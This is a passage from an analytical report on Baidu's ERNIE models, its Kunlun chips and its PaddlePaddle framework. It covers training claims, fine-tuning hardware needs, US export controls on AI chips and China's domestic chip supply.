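Baidu's strongest claim for Kunlun concerns ERNIE 5.1, released on 9 May 2026. Baidu said that month that it had trained "an important version" of the model on an all-domestic Kunlun cluster, with 97% effective training time and over 85% linear scaling at ten thousand cards. Baidu probably used PaddlePaddle, since ERNIE 5.1 comes from ERNIE 5.0. It is much less clear which stage of training the claim covers.

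ERNIE 5.1 did not have a full pre-training run of its own. While pre-training ERNIE 5.0, the ERNIE team repeatedly selected smaller networks within it, with fewer layers, experts or active experts per token, and trained them together with the full model. Any of these sub-networks could later become a separate model. The team reports that one with 35.8% of the full model's parameters and 53.7% of its active parameters performed nearly as well. According to i-SCOOP's *Ernie 5.1 from Baidu cuts compute costs while chasing top AI models*, ERNIE 5.1 has about a third of ERNIE 5.0's parameters and half of its active parameters, which is close to the proportions of that sub-network.

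CnTechPost's *Baidu releases Ernie 5.1* (2026) puts the model's pre-training cost at only 6% of that of comparable models. The cost was low because most of the learning had already happened in ERNIE 5.0, probably on Nvidia GPUs. ERNIE 5.1 later went through a four-stage process with separate expert models for code, logic and agent tasks, according to The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs*.

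"An important version" could therefore mean the extracted network after some further pre-training, one of the later stages, or a particular release of the finished model. Any of these could be a substantial job on ten thousand cards without showing that a leading model had been trained on Kunlun chips all the way from random initial weights to the finished model.

The two percentages measure reliability and coordination. Effective training time is usually the share of calendar time a cluster spends making progress, rather than stopped after a failure or repeating lost work. At 97%, a 30-day run loses about 22 hours. Reaching 97% is hard with ten thousand cards. If each card failed once in five years on average, one would fail every 4.4 hours. To stay at 97%, engineers would have about eight minutes per failure to find the fault, replace the machine, reload the last saved copy of the model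 and redo the lost work.

Linear scaling is another name for scaling efficiency. The two figures imply (0.97 × 0.85) that the cluster delivered about 82% of what its cards would have produced without failures or scaling losses.

Unlike MFU, neither figure depends on how fast a single card runs. Two clusters of identical chips could both have figures of 97% and 85%, but if the software on one reached 15% of a chip's peak on the baseline system and the software on the other reached 45%, the first would take three times as long to train the same model.

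Slow software can raise the scaling figure. Suppose each training step takes 1 second of calculation and 0.18 seconds of communication that the cluster cannot overlap with calculation, for an efficiency of 1 / 1.18, or 85%. If worse kernels double the calculation time, efficiency rises to 2 / 2.18, or 92%, although each step now takes 2.18 seconds instead of 1.18. The unadapted layout in the Titan run showed a mild version of this effect.

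A better test would be a model that Baidu pre-trained from scratch on Kunlun. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) introduces a candidate, a model with 280 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active, trained from scratch on 33.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training required about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take five weeks on 2,016 H800s at ERNIE 4.5's efficiency. 凤凰网's *百度发布最新模型文心5.5 Flash Base* (2026) reports that Baidu improved its distributed optimizer and wrote a new attention kernel for large-scale training, but does not identify the chips.

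### Fine-tuning a 300-billion-parameter model

Baidu's fine-tuning guides allow a more direct comparison between chips, because they cover the same model and the same framework. Baidu's *ERNIEKit* describes a PaddlePaddle-based toolkit for training ERNIE 4.5 on Nvidia, Kunlun and Ascend hardware. Cambricon and Hygon are not on the list. For full fine-tuning, in which every parameter can change, the 300-billion-parameter model has these minimum requirements:

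| Hardware and method | Cards | Total card memory | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 80 GB, texts of 8K tokens | 96 | 7.68 TB | 26 |
| Nvidia, 80 GB, texts of 32K tokens | 112 | 8.96 TB | 30 |
| Nvidia Hopper, 80 GB, FP8 method | 16, plus 2 TB of host memory | 1.28 TB | 4 |
| Kunlun P800, 96 GB | 112 | 10.75 TB | 36 |
| Ascend, 64 GB, optimizer data in host memory | 128 | 8.19 TB | 27 |

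The 112 P800s have about 36 bytes of memory for each model parameter, which takes up two bytes in BF16. Training typically also needs a more precise 32-bit copy of each parameter (4 bytes), two running averages for the optimizer (8 bytes) and a gradient, the calculated direction of change (up to 4 bytes). The total is up to 18 bytes per parameter, or 5.4 TB for the whole model. This averages about 48 GB per card, half of its memory. The other half is available for intermediate results, communication buffers and the extra load on cards that hold more than an equal share of the layers.

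On 96 Nvidia GPUs, the same 18 bytes would take 56 GB per card and leave 24 GB free. Kunlun's backend may use memory less efficiently. But the Kunlun guide does not give the text length, and 32K tokens also require 112 Nvidia GPUs, so the two requirements may be closer than they look.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, needs only 16 P800s. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix and a rank of 32, the correction has 524,288 adjustable numbers, less than 1% of the original 67 million. Gradients and optimizer data shrink in proportion. The frozen weights still occupy 600 GB in BF16, or 37.5 GB on each of the 16 cards. On Nvidia hardware, ERNIEKit can compress the frozen weights to 4 or 8 bits and run on four GPUs. The Kunlun guide doesn't include this option.

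The largest gap comes from a low-precision method that cuts the Nvidia minimum for full fine-tuning from 96 GPUs to 16. According to Baidu's *FP8 QAT*, the method stores parameters in FP8 and gradients in BF16, and moves all the optimizer data to the host computer's memory. The 16 GPUs then hold 300 GB of parameters and 600 GB of gradients, which leaves some of their combined 1,280 GB of memory for intermediate results. The method also multiplies the data by a fixed matrix, called a Hadamard matrix, to keep training stable at low precision.

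Baidu specifies this method only for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800, and not for the older Ampere chips, which lack FP8 arithmetic. The Kunlun guide has no equivalent, so the documented minimum on Kunlun remains 112 cards. Memory alone may not be the obstacle, because 16 P800s have 1,536 GB, and the BF16 parameters and gradients would need 1,200 GB if the optimizer data were kept on the host. Baidu would still have to write and test software that moves data between the host and the cards without slowing training too much.

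The Kunlun software was also still changing quickly. The guide's installation steps use a development build of PaddlePaddle dated 16 October 2025 and an extra package of Kunlun operators dated two days earlier. Its only sample command runs LoRA on a much smaller model, with 21 billion parameters.

For Ascend, Baidu's quick-start guide goes further, with complete scripts for both full fine-tuning and LoRA on the 300-billion-parameter model. Full fine-tuning uses eight machines with 16 cards each and splits the model into 16 successive stages, each on eight cards. Baidu recommends 160 cards because the minimum of 128 works only if the host stores the optimizer data. LoRA needs 16 cards, as on Kunlun.

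The scripts connect Ascend through PaddlePaddle's plug-in and switch off several optimizations, including merged kernels for two common operations. The guide also advises users to turn off Huawei's online compilation and warns of a long wait before the first results. Baidu had verified the setup only on machines with x86 processors, the type made by Intel and AMD, and not on Arm machines. The sample run stops after 200 training steps, and Baidu doesn't report its speed.

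## Export restrictions, chip supply and rival software, 2022–2026

Baidu's instructions for pre-training ERNIE 4.5 specify Nvidia's H800, a chip that exists only because of American export rules. Those rules and China's response to them largely determine the value of PaddlePaddle's work on Chinese chips, because a company that can buy Nvidia's best hardware has little reason to use a less mature backend.

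### US rules and Chinese countermeasures

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Nvidia now needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 there, so it designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips. The A800's links ran at 400 GB a second, compared with 600 for the A100, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Slower links hurt large training runs, but each chip calculated as fast as before, and software that overlaps communication with calculation could recover much of the loss.

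The bureau closed this route a year later with a second rule, also called *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. The controls now used total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H800 has a TPP of about 15,800 (990 × 16). Nvidia responded with the H20, which has fast memory but a TPP of only about 2,400.

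In 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip, then in August approved sales on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. By then the Chinese government was discouraging purchases. It raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another chip designed for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of an earlier antitrust review.

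The United States then made a larger concession with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Since 15 January 2026, officials have considered applications to sell the much faster H200 to China case by case instead of presuming denial. Exporters must show that American customers will not have to wait, limit shipments to China and Macau to half of those to American users, and have an independent US laboratory test the chips. Routing the chips through the United States also let the government collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

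Chinese officials again obstructed such purchases. In August 2026, ServerNews' *Baidu полагается на производство ИИ-чипов Kunlunxin на фоне запретов США* (2026) described a Chinese veto on all of them, but the veto cannot have been complete, because Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason or saying whether the halt was permanent (Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

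Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, as a way to stop them from getting around the restrictions like this. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already did so have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

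The threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H200s, which have the same peak speed as the H800. Baidu's launch script for pre-training ERNIE 4.5 uses 2,016 H800s, which would come to 32 million TPP. Baidu recommends at least 96 for fully fine-tuning the same model, which would come to 1.5 million. A data centre with no other Chinese customers could therefore rent out enough chips for the fine-tuning, but not for the pre-training, without reaching the threshold. It might still need a licence, because the rule also restricts chip exports to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

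### How many chips Chinese makers can supply

PaddlePaddle's support for Chinese chips helps only developers who can get them. The market research firm IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, of which Nvidia supplied 2.2 million, AMD 160,000 and Chinese companies 1.65 million, or 41%. The table uses the IDC data in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), and its last four card counts are calculated from percentages.

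| Chinese maker | Cards shipped in 2025 | Share of Chinese makers' total |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 49% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 16% |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 7% |
| Hygon | about 82,000 | 5% |
| MetaX | about 66,000 | 4% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | about 50,000 | 3% |
| Others | about 140,000 | 9% |

Huawei, Kunlunxin, Cambricon and Hygon, the four makers for which PaddlePaddle publishes daily builds, together shipped about 1.13 million cards, two thirds of the Chinese total and 28% of the whole market. However, nearly three quarters of those cards came from Huawei, which has its own framework, and only a tenth came from Baidu's subsidiary, Kunlunxin.

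The cards also differ greatly in speed. The P800 has a peak of 345 teraFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, according to 快科技's *百度昆仑芯M100首次展出* (2026), compared with 148 for the H20 and about 990 for the H200. Even if all 116,000 Kunlun cards were P800s, their combined peak would equal that of only about 40,000 H200s. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales in a single quarter of 2026 would correspond to 80,000 H200s, twice as many. Kunlun's appeal depends heavily on which Nvidia chips the two governments allow, because the P800 is on paper more than twice as fast as the H20 but only about a third as fast as the H200.

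DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end data-centre accelerators in 2026, up 136%. This implies about 900,000 in 2025, so DIGITIMES evidently counts fewer types of card than IDC. Despite the forecast growth, it expects Chinese makers to have only about 13% of the world market, held back by low yields (too few of the chips made work), an unstable supply of high-bandwidth memory and the dominance of CUDA.

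Better software can ease only the last of these. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Without it, even a fast processor sits idle much of the time because data arrives too slowly. The United States restricted exports of this memory to China in 2024, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some experts see the memory as a key chokepoint for Huawei's Ascend chips.

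Kunlunxin also has to compete for production capacity. Samsung made the first Kunlun chips, but the November 2026 rule gives foreign manufacturers fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is unrestricted if its designer lacks US approval. In China, the authorities reportedly allocate advanced capacity centrally. *Chinese GPU industry*, by the consultancy Sinolytics, puts Huawei first in line, followed by companies such as Cambricon, T-Head and MetaX. It does not mention Kunlunxin, though its list may be incomplete.

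In August 2026 Baidu's Shen Dou told investors that China's supply of AI chips would probably remain limited for some time. He gave this as a reason for confidence in Kunlunxin, because customers were increasingly looking for good domestic chips (ServerNews). But the shortage also limits how many cards Kunlunxin can sell.

The chip supply is adequate for training a single model. Training ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base took about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, whatever chips Baidu used. Ten thousand P800s would need 20 days for this at the 47% MFU that Baidu reports for ERNIE 4.5, and 40 days at half that efficiency. A company that already has such a cluster can therefore tolerate fairly poor software. The shortage matters more across the industry, where many companies need chips for experiments, failed runs and serving finished models to users.

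### Kunlun's next chips and customers

Some of the new supply is meant for inference rather than training. Kunlunxin's M100, an inference chip that went on sale in 2026, is built with an entirely domestic supply chain and aimed at the same uses as Nvidia's H20 (快科技). In September it joined an official list of secure and reliable AI chips, which makes it easier to sell to buyers who must use domestic technology.

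A chip can be good at inference and slow at training because the two depend on different parts of it. To generate one token for one user with a 14-billion-parameter model, the chip must read 28 GB of 16-bit weights but does only about two operations per weight. On an H20, the reading takes about 7 milliseconds and the arithmetic about 0.2, so memory speed matters most. Training applies each weight to thousands of tokens at a time, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit.

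Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said in November 2026 that demand for training and inference was now about equal and that inference would drive long-term growth, according to Eastmoney's *百度加快布局推理芯片 昆仑芯M300与天池1024卡超节点计划明年上市* (2026). Kunlunxin's M300, planned for 2027, is supposed to handle both training and inference, but Baidu has not published its specifications. Until then, the P800, introduced in 2024, remains Kunlunxin's main training chip.

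Baidu also plans to release a supernode with 1,024 cards in 2027, a year earlier than it had scheduled one of about that size. A supernode links accelerators so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. This one has eight optically connected cabinets of 128 cards each, and a person familiar with the plans said it would use the M300 (东方财富网). The host processors can come from Intel, AMD or Hygon, so the machine may contain American chips.

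Baidu advertises a 2.5-fold gain in training performance over the previous generation but does not say whether the gain is per card or per system. Its earlier supernodes have 256 and 512 cards. If the gain is per system, each card would be only 25% faster than in the 512-card version and slower than in the 256-card version.

According to Baidu, one of the new supernodes can train a model with 5 trillion parameters. At 18 bytes per parameter, the weights, gradients and optimizer data would take 90 TB, or 88 GB per card. A P800 has 96 GB, which would leave little room for intermediate results, so the M300 will need more memory, or PaddlePaddle will have to store some of the data elsewhere or at lower precision. Baidu's maximum cluster size of 500,000 cards is more than four times the number Kunlunxin shipped in 2025.

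By November 2026 Baidu had sold more than 30 Kunlun clusters, though it did not give their sizes. Tencent is a customer of Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip unit, while ByteDance has denied buying from it. Reports disagree about how much Kunlunxin depends on Baidu. In June 2026 a Kunlunxin source said that sales to outside customers had overtaken those to Baidu (东方财富网), but *Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (The Straits Times, June 2026) describes Baidu as the main buyer.

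Kunlunxin has applied confidentially to list its shares in Hong Kong, reportedly at a target value of US$50 billion. The Straits Times, citing The Information, reported that prospective investors were asked to buy chips worth three to seven times as much as the shares they wanted. If so, some of Kunlunxin's sales may reflect demand for its shares more than satisfaction with its chips or software.

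### Training without PaddlePaddle

Tencent and other outside customers can buy Kunlun cards without having to use PaddlePaddle. A team with years of PyTorch code would normally prefer a PyTorch backend for a new chip to switching frameworks. The telecom operator China Mobile ordered more than a billion yuan worth of Kunlun accelerators, which a ServerNews headline describes as CUDA-compatible. Compatibility may be only partial, but Kunlunxin has a commercial reason to support software other than its parent's.

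Huawei's customers can also use PyTorch through torch_npu, an extension that Huawei maintains. It adds Ascend as a device and calls Huawei's kernels, so developers can keep most of their Python code. To run finished models, they can use vLLM, a widely used open-source program whose plug-in system works much like PaddlePaddle's Custom Device. A hardware developer supplies a plug-in with code for the chip's workers, attention and communication, and the user installs it alongside vLLM. Developers from Huawei's Ascend team helped design the plug-in system, and IBM uses it for its Spyre accelerator.

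PyTorch-based software on Ascend also has problems, such as the missing operators in the KunPeng ocean model and Yu's twelve patches. PaddlePaddle would have an advantage if its Ascend backend were clearly faster or more complete, but Baidu has not published the training speeds that would show this. PyTorch also has more ready-made models, and even Baidu's Qianfan team started from models by Meta and Alibaba.

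Huawei's own framework, MindSpore, has a longer record of large-scale training on Chinese chips than PaddlePaddle, beginning with PanGu-α, which came months before Titan. In 2025 Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters, also without PaddlePaddle. It used 8,192 Ascend chips, more than four times as many as Baidu's largest published Ascend run.

Alibaba, whose subsidiary T-Head was the second-largest Chinese supplier in 2025, has also begun training models on its own chips. Liu's *Alibaba and Baidu Adopt Their Own AI Chips* cites four people with direct knowledge who said that both companies had partly replaced Nvidia chips with their own for training. Each large Chinese chip supplier can therefore support training with its own engineers and choice of software.

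PaddlePaddle is probably most useful to a company with several makes of chip. Tom's Hardware's *China's GPU cloud consolidates around Baidu and Huawei* describes how combining different chips reduces dependence on a single supplier but requires special software to manage their uneven performance. PaddlePaddle already measures each device's speed and uses the results to divide a model among the devices, as it did for Titan. But few companies besides Baidu have the engineers to run such mixed systems, and PyTorch can also support several makes through separate extensions.

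PaddlePaddle matters most to Baidu, which has written its ERNIE models in it and would have to rebuild years of training software to switch to another framework. For other Chinese developers, it is one of several ways to train models without Nvidia chips.

### The dispute over the controls

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, was the best-known critic of the restrictions. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News). Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake, but others had made a similar argument from the start. After the 2022 rule, a member of Congress relayed a constituent's warning that Chinese and other foreign products would fill the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not dispute this prediction in its 2023 rule, but replied that it shared concerns about putting American companies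 at a disadvantage and would keep the controls as focused as possible.

The 41% Chinese share of the market in 2025 fits that prediction, as does Baidu's and Alibaba's use of domestic chips for training. It's hard to say how much of this the American controls caused. China adopted a policy to build a world-leading chip industry in 2014, and many of its local governments' recent computing centres came with implicit instructions to buy Chinese. Baidu's work on Kunlun and Huawei chips began before the 2022 rule, so the controls did not start it, though they may have sped it up. China's resistance to the H20 and H200 suggests that lifting the controls would not simply restore Nvidia's old position.

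Supporters of the controls argue that selling more advanced chips to China would fill a gap that its own industry cannot yet close. The supply figures support this argument. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review by the Bank of Finland's research institute, reports that computing power is scarce in China and attributes this partly to American, Japanese and Dutch limits on chipmaking equipment. Baidu's use of Nvidia hardware to train ERNIE 4.5, and probably ERNIE 5.0, is further evidence of the gap, because Baidu had its own chip and framework and a strong incentive to use them.

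The two sides often argue about different controls. Restrictions on Nvidia's chips create demand for Kunlun and Ascend, while restrictions on manufacturing equipment and memory limit how much of that demand Chinese companies can meet. A government could relax the chip restrictions and keep the others, as the United States did to some extent with the H200. Chinese companies would then gain computing power immediately but have less reason to move their software away from CUDA.

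Much of that software work would remain useful if policy changed. A kernel that Baidu has debugged for the P800 keeps working and often provides a starting point for the next chip, whereas yield problems return with each new manufacturing process. But Baidu and the chipmakers must maintain the software as models and frameworks change, and they will find that easier to justify if their customers cannot go back to Nvidia.
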